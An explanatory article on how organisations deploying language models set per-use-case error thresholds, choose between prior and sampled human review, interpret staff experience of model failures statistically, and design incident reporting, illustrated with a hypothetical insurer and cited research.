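# How organisations set reliability thresholds and human oversight rules for language models across teams

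## What does governing the reliability of language models across teams involve?

Language models are computer programs that produce text in response to a written request. Organisations use them to summarise documents, answer customers and write software, but some of their output is wrong. Governing their reliability means setting a threshold for how often a model may be wrong at a given job, and deciding who checks its work, who can stop it and who may change those rules. The subject concerns deployers, which are organisations that use an AI system in their own work or offer it to their customers, whoever built the model. AI developers set a different kind of threshold, which restricts a model once it shows a dangerous capability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

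Reliability has an engineering meaning here. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) calls a system reliable if it performs its intended function dependably over a stated period and under stated conditions. They argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. A figure such as "98% accurate" means little without them. For example, a summary of an insurance file can get every fact right but omit the date that determines the claim, and the definition of failure has to settle whether that omission counts as an error.

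### The decisions and who makes them

Decisions are made for each use case, meaning one model applied to one task by one group of users. Somebody must decide whether the model may do the task at all and set the tolerable error rate, which is the share of outputs that are wrong by a standard stated for that use case. The tolerable rate depends heavily on severity, or how much harm an error does if nobody catches it. Human oversight covers the arrangements that let people check, correct, override or stop the system. The power to stop it needs particular care, because an engineer on a night shift may have the password to switch a system off but not know whether she is allowed to use it.

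Large companies usually divide this work much as they do for other business risks. The board or senior executives decide how much risk to accept. The manager whose team does the work proposes the use case and answers for the results. Specialists in risk, law and security review the proposal, and the IT department controls access. Many companies also sort use cases into risk tiers, with the same level of approval, testing and oversight for every use case in a tier. In a small firm, one or two people may do all of this.

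Governance is often less orderly in practice. In *Approaches to Responsible Governance of GenAI in Organizations*, Joshi, Hassani and colleagues (2025) reviewed existing governance frameworks and held weekly discussions with industry experts. They found that many of the frameworks leave unclear who is accountable for putting the rules into effect and monitoring the results. A use case can also arise without a formal decision. *Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Companies* (Schneider, Kuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a marketing employee who asks a chatbot to summarise a news article, improves the prompt over time, and then shares the result as a small app, without involving a developer or starting an approval process. Such unapproved use is usually called shadow AI.

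### An invented insurer

A hypothetical insurer has three teams using one vendor's model. The claims team uses it to summarise 12,000 files a month for the handlers who decide what to pay. Customer service runs a chatbot that holds 40,000 conversations a month. The software team uses an agent, a language model that takes actions through software tools as well as writing text, to make 600 changes a month to live systems.

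At an error rate of 1%, the insurer would get 120 faulty summaries, 400 faulty conversations and 6 faulty changes every month. The six changes could easily do the most damage. One of them might take down the system that pays claims, while a handler with the file open can correct many of the 120 summaries. A single maximum error rate for the whole company would probably be too strict for one team or too lax for another.

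A risk appetite is a general statement by an organisation's leaders of how much risk they accept in pursuit of their aims. An insurer's board, for example, might declare that it accepts minor inaccuracies in internal documents but has very little tolerance for wrong information about a customer's cover. This statement guides people, but it is too general for them to judge from last week's chatbot transcripts whether the company has gone too far. A risk threshold is a measurable limit for a use case that triggers a stated action when crossed. Without that action, it would only be a target. The claims team might decide that if more than 2% (an invented figure) of the summaries checked in a month omit a fact that bears on payment, handlers will go back to reading the whole file until the rate falls.

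Organisations set thresholds to catch problems before they become incidents. An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm or disruption, though legal definitions differ. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not, either because someone caught it or because of luck.

The two main forms of human review are prior review, in which a person approves each output or action before it takes effect, and sampled review, in which a person checks a share of outputs, usually afterwards. The choice between them depends largely on volume. The software team makes 600 changes over 20 working days, or 30 a day, which a few engineers could plausibly approve one by one. The chatbot's 40,000 conversations a month are too many for people to approve while customers wait. Reviewing a 1% sample, or 400 transcripts a month, would give a rough estimate of how often the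 chatbot is wrong, but it would come too late to help a customer who has already acted on a wrong answer.

Prior review can prevent harm, but only from errors the reviewer notices. The detection rate is the share of the model's errors that a reviewer catches. It is lowered by automation bias, the tendency to accept automated suggestions without enough checking. Even so, having a reviewer changes how much reliability a task needs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) attribute the wide adoption of AI coding assistants to this review, since a programmer normally approves the output before it takes effect. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working on its own.

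### Why rules for ordinary software fit badly

Companies have long controlled software by testing a program, approving it, and testing it again when somebody changes it. This works because an ordinary program usually returns the same output for the same input, and because many of its failures are easy to see, such as a crash, an error message, or an empty field. Both assumptions hold less well for language models, which also often change without any action by the deployer.

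**The same request can get different answers.** A model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and normally picks each one at random from a weighted list of candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at zero, where the model should always pick the most likely token, answers to the same request often differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that one model gave 80 different answers when sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers varied because servers process requests in batches whose size changes with traffic, and batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers, which changes the rounding. A modified set-up made all 1,000 answers identical but ran more slowly, taking 42 seconds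 instead of 26 in a separate test.

The Feynman answers first diverged over his birthplace, with 992 giving "Queens, New York" and 8 giving "New York City". Both are true, so a deployer can accept that variation. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, show a case where variation does matter. They gave a small Google model an imaginary borrower's income and debts, along with rules for classifying his risk, and ran five wordings of the question 100 times each. Debt payments took 40% of the borrower's income, which made him a medium risk under those rules. The wording strongly affected how often the model called him a high risk instead, and asking it to review the figures did not fix this. With one wording, the model sometimes answered "High risk" and corrected itself a few lines later. That wording scored 100% if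 the scorer counted the whole response, and less if the scorer counted only the first classification. The size of these effects may differ in other models, but testing them is difficult for the same reason. Each answer is one draw from a distribution, so one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct.

Rabanser and colleagues scored this kind of variation by running each task five times, taking *p*, the share of successes on that task, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all the tasks. Suppose two agents both succeed 90% of the time. A predictable agent always completes the same nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth, so *p* is either 1 or 0 and the score is 1. An erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on every task and, over many runs, scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64. A manager can keep the tenth task away from the predictable agent but can't know which tasks to keep away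 from the erratic one. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the researchers found that accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which combines consistency with measures of robustness and predictability and showed only small gains.

**Errors read as fluently as correct text.** In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models sixty graduate-level economics problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage of about 37 words. The passage lowered the chance of a correct answer by 12.3 percentage points on average. When the prompt also asked for an explanation, the passage cut accuracy from 62% to 49%, but the share of responses whose answer followed from the reasoning shown barely changed, from 86% to 85%. The models also rated the problems with the added passage as easier. Exam questions with planted distractions differ from office work, although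 insurance files also contain many irrelevant paragraphs. A reviewer who checks only whether a summary is coherent would have little chance of spotting this kind of failure and would need to compare the summary with the file.

**Performance varies between similar tasks.** Akimitsu's problems all came from one subject at one level, and each had a single verifiable answer. Without the irrelevant passage, the models together got the easiest right 98.7% of the time and the hardest 0.3% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues found that many agents coped well with technical faults, such as a tool that failed to respond, but had trouble when their instructions were paraphrased. They give "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as an example of two phrasings that an agent should treat the same. This variation is the reason to set thresholds by use case. If the insurer's model summarises motor claims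 well, that is some evidence that it will summarise household claims well, but not enough to skip testing it on them.

**Vendors change their models.** *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that in traditional software, a company tests a new version of a component and explicitly adopts it. When a model runs on a vendor's servers, the vendor has much of the control over when it changes. Vendors announce some changes in advance. Microsoft retires a model version on its Azure cloud service 18 months after launch, and customers can test the replacement starting about 90 days before the retirement. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises minimum notice periods unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster.

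Other changes are harder to see. Many vendors offer both a fixed snapshot, which should stay the same, and an alias, a general name that points to whichever version the vendor currently recommends. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that the alias "deepseek-chat", from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, had covered ten documented releases in 19 months. Of the nine providers examined, five documented fixed snapshots that customers could select, and only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias pointed to. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model on its servers was the one in its published safety evaluations.

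Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tried to detect model changes from outside the provider. Every hour for more than four months, they queried 189 APIs, the connections through which customers' software sends requests to models, and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next tokens. Shifts in those probabilities pointed to 37 changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and host. The method only works where the provider reveals the probabilities, so the count is a poor guide to how often closed models change. A detected change also does not mean that the answers got worse.

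Even when a model snapshot is fixed, the product around it can change. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium because the interface seemed to freeze while the model worked. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), this was one of three product changes behind the complaints, and the underlying model had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* adds that the API was unaffected. A company with programmers on Claude Code and a chatbot on the API could therefore have had complaints from only the programmers. Such problems can also be slow to come to light. When infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers in August 2025, the first reports were hard to tell from the normal variation in user feedback, as Anthropic's *A postmortem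 of three recent issues* explains, and the company opened its investigation only late in the month.

Pan and colleagues hold that evidence of reliability stops being valid when the model, the documents it searches or the tools it uses change. The insurer's January test of its claims summaries may therefore not apply to the system it uses in June.

**Teams that share a model can share its faults.** *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's theoretical result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker separately but leave them worse off as a group, because they all fail on the same cases. Suppose the insurer's claims team has one copy of the model write each summary and a second copy check it, and each copy overlooks a policy exclusion in 5% of files. Both copies would miss the exclusion in 0.25% of files, or 30 a month, if their errors were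 independent, but in 5%, or 600 a month, if they failed on the same files. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which the failures of agents built on the same model were so strongly correlated that multiplying the agents' separate reliabilities gave the wrong result.

Buying a second model from another vendor protects against shared errors less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on a large set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568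 yes-or-no questions, although some of the answers may have leaked into the training data. Neither study measured teams within one organisation, but if the insurer's claims team finds that its model misreads a flood exclusion and tells customer service, customer service has good reason to test its chatbot on the same clause.

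## What can one person's experience of a model's failures show?

Few employees see an error rate for the model they use, so they judge it from the answers they remember. Two people may well reach different conclusions about the same system. At the insurer, a claims handler who has read 60 summaries and found nothing wrong will probably tell her team that the tool works, while a colleague who found a serious omission in one of his first 20 will tell them to be careful.

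### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the first handler compared all 60 summaries with their files. If every summary has the same probability *p* of containing an error, independently of the others, the chance of *n* correct summaries in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A run of 60 correct summaries would happen 55% of the time at an error rate of 1%, 16% of the time at 3%, and less than once in 500 tries at 10%. Her record is therefore strong evidence against a 10% error rate but almost no evidence against a 1% rate.

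Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the handler finds no faults in 60 summaries, the upper 95% confidence limit on the model's fault rate is 4.9%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of files, *n*, which gives 5% here. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when the fault rate *p* is small. At 4.9%, the insurer's model would produce about 580 faulty summaries a month, and the handler can't rule that out from 60 good ones.

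The 5% is only a convention. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a note on early trials of medical treatments, recommends the full formula over the shortcut because it lets researchers choose a different figure. Using 1% instead raises the handler's upper bound to 7.4%.

Making a best guess at the failure rate, rather than setting an upper bound, requires an assumption about which rates were plausible beforehand. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. It gives an estimate of 1 in 62, or 1.6%. That is probably too pessimistic for a model that has already passed some testing, but it shows how far below the upper bound the estimate can be.

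The second handler found one error in 20 files, an observed rate of 5%. That result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1%, which would produce at least one error in 20 files 2.5% of the time, to about 25%, which would produce one or none 2.5% of the time. Across the whole team, that range amounts to between 15 and 3,000 faulty summaries a month.

These figures assume that nothing changed between the first file and the last. If the vendor replaced the model after the first handler's fortieth file, only 20 of her files concern the current model, and her upper bound is 13.9%. She also saw only one summary of each file, and the model might have written a worse one on another attempt. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, point out that interfaces that show one response can hide this randomness and may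 encourage undue trust.

### Combining several people's counts

A third handler has kept a tally for longer and found 6 errors in 400 files. The insurer can add the three records together.

| Handler | Files | Errors | Observed rate | Rates that fit (95%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 60 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 4.9% |
| Second | 20 | 1 | 5% | 0.1% to 25% |
| Third | 400 | 6 | 1.5% | 0.6% to 3.2% |
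| All three | 480 | 7 | 1.5% | 0.6% to 3.0% |

The pooled rate of 1.5% would mean about 175 faulty summaries a month. At that rate, a person who reads 60 files has a 41% chance of finding no errors, and a person who reads 20 has a 25% chance of finding at least one. Luck alone could easily explain the disagreement between the first two handlers. But the third handler supplied five sixths of the files, so the pooled rate mostly reflects that handler's work.

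Pooling the results can mislead if the handlers have different kinds of files. Suppose the second handler deals with complicated commercial claims, which make up a quarter of the insurer's monthly volume but only 20 of the 480 files in the pool. If the true error rate were 5% on commercial claims and 1.3% on the others (6 in 460), the team would be getting about 267 faulty summaries a month, not the 175 implied by the pooled rate. One error in 20 files is far too little evidence to establish a 5% rate, but it is a reason to look at more commercial files before trusting the average.

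The handlers may also have counted different things. One might record only false statements, while another also records missing dates. Their combined error count then has no clear meaning, and collecting more data won't fix that.

Unnoticed errors are harder to deal with because nobody counts them. If the first handler would notice only half of any errors, her upper bound doubles to 9.7%, or about 1,170 summaries a month. If she only skimmed the summaries and never opened the files, her clean record is very weak evidence that the model is reliable. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, tells them to check any claim of "no serious adverse effects" by asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. A manager could ask similar questions of a handler who reports no problems.

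A lack of reports is even weaker evidence. *Missing data as data* compares two cities with no reported burglaries, one where 99% of residents answered the question and one where only 10% did. An analyst could reasonably conclude that burglary is at least rare in the first city. An insurer that invites complaints about its model and receives none often has evidence more like that from the second. As a rough allowance for unreported cases in drug safety, *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests repeating a calculation with the number of observed cases multiplied by up to 10. No comparable multiplier exists for language models at work, and the right one would presumably depend on the type of error, such as a missing comma or a missing policy exclusion.

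### Near misses that feel like successes

The handlers so far have kept honest counts, but most people don't keep counts at all, and what they remember depends on how an event turned out. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in a successful mission, a near miss in which luck played a part, or a failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both differently from the manager whose mission failed.

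In further experiments, people who knew of earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley's analysis suggested that these people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. This counts against another explanation they considered, that people were sensibly treating survival as some evidence that the hazard was small. If so, showing a handler the calculated error rate may not be enough to change how safe she feels.

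How a near miss looks also affects how people respond to later danger. In an experiment about an approaching hurricane, described in Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), people who heard of an earlier near miss with no bad consequences were less likely to take precautions than people who heard of none, or of one with conspicuous bad consequences. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, similarly found that people underestimate later danger when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. *Interpreting Near Misses*, from AIHA, an association for workplace-health professionals, calls this a "resilient" reading, in which good work prevented the accident, and contrasts it with a "vulnerable" reading, in which luck prevented it.

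Suppose an insurer's model leaves a flood exclusion out of a summary, and the claims handler notices only because she remembers the customer from last year. It is true that she caught the error, and also that the next handler would have paid the claim. The second description is more useful because nothing in the process would have caught the omission. If she had caught it through a routine comparison with the policy, the first description would be fairer.

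Managers seem to have some influence over whether people notice near misses. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, research at NASA found that people recognised near misses more often when leaders stressed safety relative to goals such as efficiency, and when they emphasised the project's significance. All this work concerns hazards that could end in disaster, such as those of hurricanes and space missions. A missing paragraph in a claims summary is much less dramatic and doesn't make handlers think they could have lost everything, so they may well dismiss such near misses even more readily.

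### Losing trust after a visible error

A visible mistake can push people the other way. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 people in total. In the first, 361 people acted as a business school's admissions officer and forecast how well real past students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts, some made 15 themselves, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus on ten more students, which paid a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

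Across the admissions experiments, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with students' actual results, compared with 0.16 for people's forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model perform, and so seen it make mistakes, were less likely to bet on it. Of the 741 participants across the five experiments who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments that allowed the test, even this 83% bet on the model significantly less often than people who had not seen it perform. Confidence in the model fell from 3.04 to 2.49 on a five-point scale in the first experiment, while people's confidence in themselves did not fall significantly after they saw their own, larger errors.

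People who lose confidence in a model after seeing its mistakes are partly justified. In a later experiment, participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had watched it make forecasts expected about 15. It actually got 6 right. People who had seen no forecasts also expected to get about 17 states exactly right themselves, while the other groups expected about 9. The real figure was about 2. On average, even people who had watched the model err still expected it to get more states exactly right than they would. Some of them bet on their own forecasts anyway, which was a mistake.

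Dietvorst and colleagues could tell which choice was better because they had measured both forecasters on the same cases. When a handler stops using summaries after one bad omission, the insurer usually can't tell whether she is right or is going back to a method that misses more. To find out, it would have to measure how often handlers overlook a relevant fact when they read the whole file themselves. A handler who gives up the tool also stops collecting evidence about it, so a bad first impression can last even if the model later improves.

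A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), suggests a possible remedy: people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them, even slightly. Letting handlers edit the summaries might therefore keep them using the tool, though this doesn't show whether they should.

People's reactions to language models' errors are more mixed than those forecasting experiments would suggest. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey about fabricated or false answers, 49% of participants reported no change in their trust after such experiences, 20% a minor loss and 31% a significant one. Many adjusted their trust to what was at stake. One participant said they would never trust ChatGPT on important, complex questions in areas they knew nothing about. These are self-reports, and people who say they are cautious may be less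 careful when they are busy. Some participants had not known about hallucinations and probably lost trust when the survey showed them an example.

An error can change someone's mind about a model only if they notice it, and people can miss errors. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed people a model's reasoning with flaws planted in it. Participants who flagged the flaw reported much lower trust, while those who missed it trusted the model about as much as people normally trusted sound reasoning. Flaws of omission left trust largely intact, which is a problem for an insurer whose main worry is what a summary leaves out. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) concludes that mistakes become harder to identify as a model's language more closely resembles understanding.

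The format of an answer can change what people rely on. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Adding an explanation made participants rely more on the model's answers whether they were correct or not. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Two handlers with equally good judgement could thus come away with different opinions of one model because only one of them has a version that cites page numbers. (A later section covers the related problem of automation bias.)

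### Do organisations learn more from failure?

Organisations may learn from experience better than individuals, who can misread it in both directions. The best-known evidence that organisations learn from failure comes from a study of orbital launches by companies and government programmes. Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010) concluded that organisations learned more effectively from failures than from successes. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. The researchers estimated that organisations retained 89% of the knowledge gained from a failure after a year, compared with 34% of the knowledge gained from a success.

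Two space shuttle flights illustrate how a near miss can receive less scrutiny than a disaster involving the same kind of fault. Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during its launch in 2002 but completed its mission, and the incident prompted little investigation. Foam also broke off Columbia in January 2003, and the shuttle was destroyed on its return, killing its crew of seven. Investigators then conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

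The statistical evidence is weaker than the story. Bennett and Snyder, in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, list Madsen and Desai's paper among several that estimate the chance of failure from an organisation's running totals of past successes and past failures. Bennett and Snyder show that this method can find learning where there is none. Between one failed launch and the next, the total of past failures stays the same while the total of past successes rises by one with each successful launch. Among launches with the same number of past failures, the next failure therefore always comes when the success count is highest. A researcher who fits a line to such data will tend to find that past successes make failure more likely and past failures make it less likely, whatever really happened.

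A second problem is that a running total includes every past outcome, which makes the usual tests of statistical significance far too easy to pass. Bennett and Snyder generated 1,000 random datasets with a constant 1% failure rate and no learning, and most of them produced a "significant" effect.

Bennett and Snyder then turned to records of 111,719 liver transplants in the United States. The old method, applied to a subset of hospitals, again suggested strong learning from failure, but the effect was only about half as large as in random data built to resemble the same records. When they used a method based only on recent operations, they found no direct evidence of learning. A patient's death within a day of surgery was associated with a slightly higher risk for the next patient at that hospital, though the estimate was imprecise. Bennett and Snyder do not conclude that organisations never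 learn from failure, and they accept that some earlier studies may escape their criticism because of differences in method. But the 89% and 34% figures come from an extension of the kind of model they criticise, so they should have little influence on a decision about AI.

*Learning from My Successes and Others’ Failure* (2013) followed 71 heart surgeons through more than 6,500 procedures and found that they learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, the reverse of the rocket result. Bennett and Snyder's list also includes heart-surgeon research from 2013, so the same caution applies here. *Giving up learning from failures?* found that surgeons reached a point where they stopped learning from their own failures.

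Even if the rocket finding is correct, it may not apply well to language models. A failed launch is obvious, and the operator has strong reasons to investigate it. A faulty summary may go unnoticed, and a handler who does notice can correct it in a minute and move on. Hospital nursing is probably a closer comparison. Bennett and Snyder quote a study by Tucker and Edmondson, who observed nurses dealing with everyday failures and concluded that hospitals were not learning from them. The launch operator can also redesign the rocket, but the insurer can't change the vendor's model, only its own prompts, its checks and the tasks it assigns. If the vendor replaces that model, lessons that staff still remember may no longer be true.

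University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports that the researchers did not rule out learning from success in other settings. Desai advised organisations to analyse small failures and near misses without waiting for a major failure. That advice seems sound for the insurer and doesn't depend on the disputed regression.

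### What a single case can establish

One person's experience can be excellent evidence of how a model fails, though it is poor evidence of how often. A single verified case proves that a kind of failure exists. For example, after a customer moves house halfway through the policy year, the model's summary might apply the old address's flood exclusion to a claim at the new one. Whoever compiled the insurer's test files may never have thought of that combination, but a claims handler would recognise the error at once and know that it would have changed the payment.

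Rare failures can escape even a well-chosen test. If this one affects 1 file in 2,000, a random test set of 300 files has an 86% chance of containing no example. The insurer processes 12,000 files a month, so its handlers will meet about six. (How large a formal test needs to be is a matter for a later section.)

Drug regulators already treat reports from practice in roughly this way. Some side effects appear only after a medicine goes on sale, when far more people take it than took part in the trials. Voluntary reports can bring such an effect to light, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of these reports to decide how common the effect is. The guidance instead recommends the rule of three, which is based on the number of people in the trials who did not have the effect.

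A handler's report still needs checking. She may have uploaded the wrong file, or the model may have made a one-off mistake. If she saves the file and the summary, a colleague can run the same request several more times, then try it on the files of other customers who moved house. Without the saved file and summary, the team has only her recollection that something went wrong with an address.

No single handler is likely to see a pattern. With 40 handlers reading 300 files each, the six cases in a month would probably go to six different people. Each would correct one odd summary and carry on, and the other 34 handlers would see nothing unusual.

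## How do failures get reported and turned into rules?

If six claims handlers each correct one odd summary, together they have enough evidence to find a fault in the insurer's system, but only if somebody compares the six cases. An incident process is meant to bring such cases together. Staff notice a failure, report it and preserve the record. Somebody then judges how urgent it is, finds the cause, chooses a fix, tells other teams and checks that the fix worked.

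In a hypothetical case, a customer about to travel for seven weeks asks the insurer's chatbot whether her home insurance covers a burst pipe while she is away. The chatbot says yes, but her policy stops covering burst pipes once the home has been empty for 30 days. A few days later, she phones to change her payment date and mentions the trip. The employee who answers happens to know the rule, so he corrects the chatbot's answer and arranges extra cover. The customer has lost nothing, but the chatbot may still be giving other people the same wrong answer.

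### Who notices

Automatic monitoring can miss a chatbot's failure when the chatbot replies quickly and without an error message. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that this weakness is common, based on Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other software. The false alarm rate was also higher for the AI services, at 11.0% compared with 3.8% for the others.

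These records come from one company, Microsoft, which was running the services for others, and they end in early 2024. Most of the serious incidents were slowdowns, outages or failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved bad output or faulty content filters. Users often found the bad output themselves, so an insurer that worries mainly about wrong answers would probably depend on people to find errors even more than Microsoft did.

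Outsiders find nearly all publicly recorded AI failures. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) analysed 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on press reports. Internal monitoring detected 24 of them, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases revealed the other 456.

The 5% is weak evidence of how many failures companies catch. Faults that a company finds and fixes quietly seldom reach the press, so they seldom enter the database, a bias that Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose monitoring catches 800 of every 1,000 failures, and 4 of those 800 become public, along with 76 of the 200 it misses. Monitoring would then account for 4 of the 80 public incidents, or 5%, even though it caught 80% of all failures. The sample also covers many kinds of AI besides language models.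 The researchers narrowed it from 1,365 records by removing earlier incidents, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other cases they considered less relevant.

Mumtaz and colleagues used a program to search the reports for keywords, so a company that monitored its system but never told a journalist would look much like one that did no monitoring. They classed 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as at least partly meeting the EU AI Act's monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3% of the rest. But the classification was based partly on how each incident was discovered, so incidents found by monitoring were likely to meet the requirement almost by definition. The gap is therefore poor evidence that monitoring improves the rest of a company's governance.

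### What counts as an incident

Staff also need to know which failures to report, and published definitions differ on whether the chatbot's answer counts. The AI Incident Database accepts reports of alleged harm and "near harm". *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes near harm as a chain of events that could readily have hurt someone if an outside factor had not intervened. One example is a bank employee who stops a customer from sending money to a scammer. The insurer's employee did something similar. The event would usually not qualify if the chatbot's own safeguard had blocked the answer, and neither would a wrong answer that nobody relied on.

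In its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event that leads directly or indirectly to harm, such as injury, a violation of rights or damage to property. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

The EU AI Act defines only a "serious incident". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that this definition rests mainly on harm that has occurred. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. According to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), the Act's main duty to report such incidents applies to high-risk systems, which probably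 don't include a home insurer's chatbot.

| Definition | The employee corrects the answer in time | The pipe bursts and the customer is uninsured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database | Near harm, if a public source documents it | Incident, if a public source documents it |
| OECD | Probably a hazard | Incident, if her loss counts as harm to property |
| EU AI Act | Not a serious incident | Serious incident only if the system is a cause of serious harm |

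If the insurer copied the EU wording into its staff handbook, it might learn nothing from this fault until a customer's house flooded. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% did major harm. A hospital that recorded only major harm would have missed over 99% of those incidents. By contrast, in an early classification of 100 cases published by the AI Incident Database, 41 had caused harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. Near misses rarely make the news, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking them in AI.

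A near miss is useful evidence only if it shares a cause with the harm the insurer wants to prevent. The chatbot's error does, because the same answer would have left the next customer uninsured.

The insurer could ask staff to report a wrong output whenever it changed, or would have changed, what somebody did, paid or was owed. It could estimate the number of smaller errors from a sample. Asking staff to report every faulty chatbot conversation would not work, because even at an error rate of 1% there would be too many reports to find the important ones.

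Exceptions to the definition of a reportable failure need care. Wei and Heim describe US state laws that exempted encrypted data from the duty to report data breaches. Companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

### What keeps people quiet

The employee who took the call has already solved the customer's problem, and a report would only take up his time. Other people have stronger reasons to stay silent. Wei and Heim's review found that fear of being identified, and of reprisals or a damaged reputation, is a primary reason people don't report incidents. This fear can persist even when the system is anonymous. The evidence comes from other industries, but AI probably adds other reasons. A handler who approved a faulty summary would be reporting her own failure to check it.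 Someone who used an unapproved chatbot would have to admit using it, and someone who likes an approved one may worry that a report will get it withdrawn.

Aviation's best-known reporting system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can penalise airlines and pilots, chose NASA, which has no such power, to run it. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the FAA cannot use them for enforcement, with certain exceptions. The FAA also involved the industry early in the design. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and regularly sends out information about hazards, so people can see that their reports are used.

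Copying these features does not guarantee success. US railways have a similar confidential system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of 800 companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would readily take part, because these companies compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information. A deployer's internal system avoids some of this problem because the reports stay inside one company.

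Wei and Heim also argue that systems for learning and for holding people responsible usually need different designs. Someone who expects a fine has little reason to volunteer information. The insurer could send reports to a small team that has no say in appraisals or bonuses. That team would know who reported the error, so it could ask for the transcript, which would be difficult with a fully anonymous form. It would remove the name before passing the case on. Deliberate misconduct, such as disabling a safeguard, would go through a separate disciplinary procedure.

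Removing the name from a report achieves little in a small office, because everyone knows who took the call. The manager's reaction to the first few reports probably matters more there than the form.

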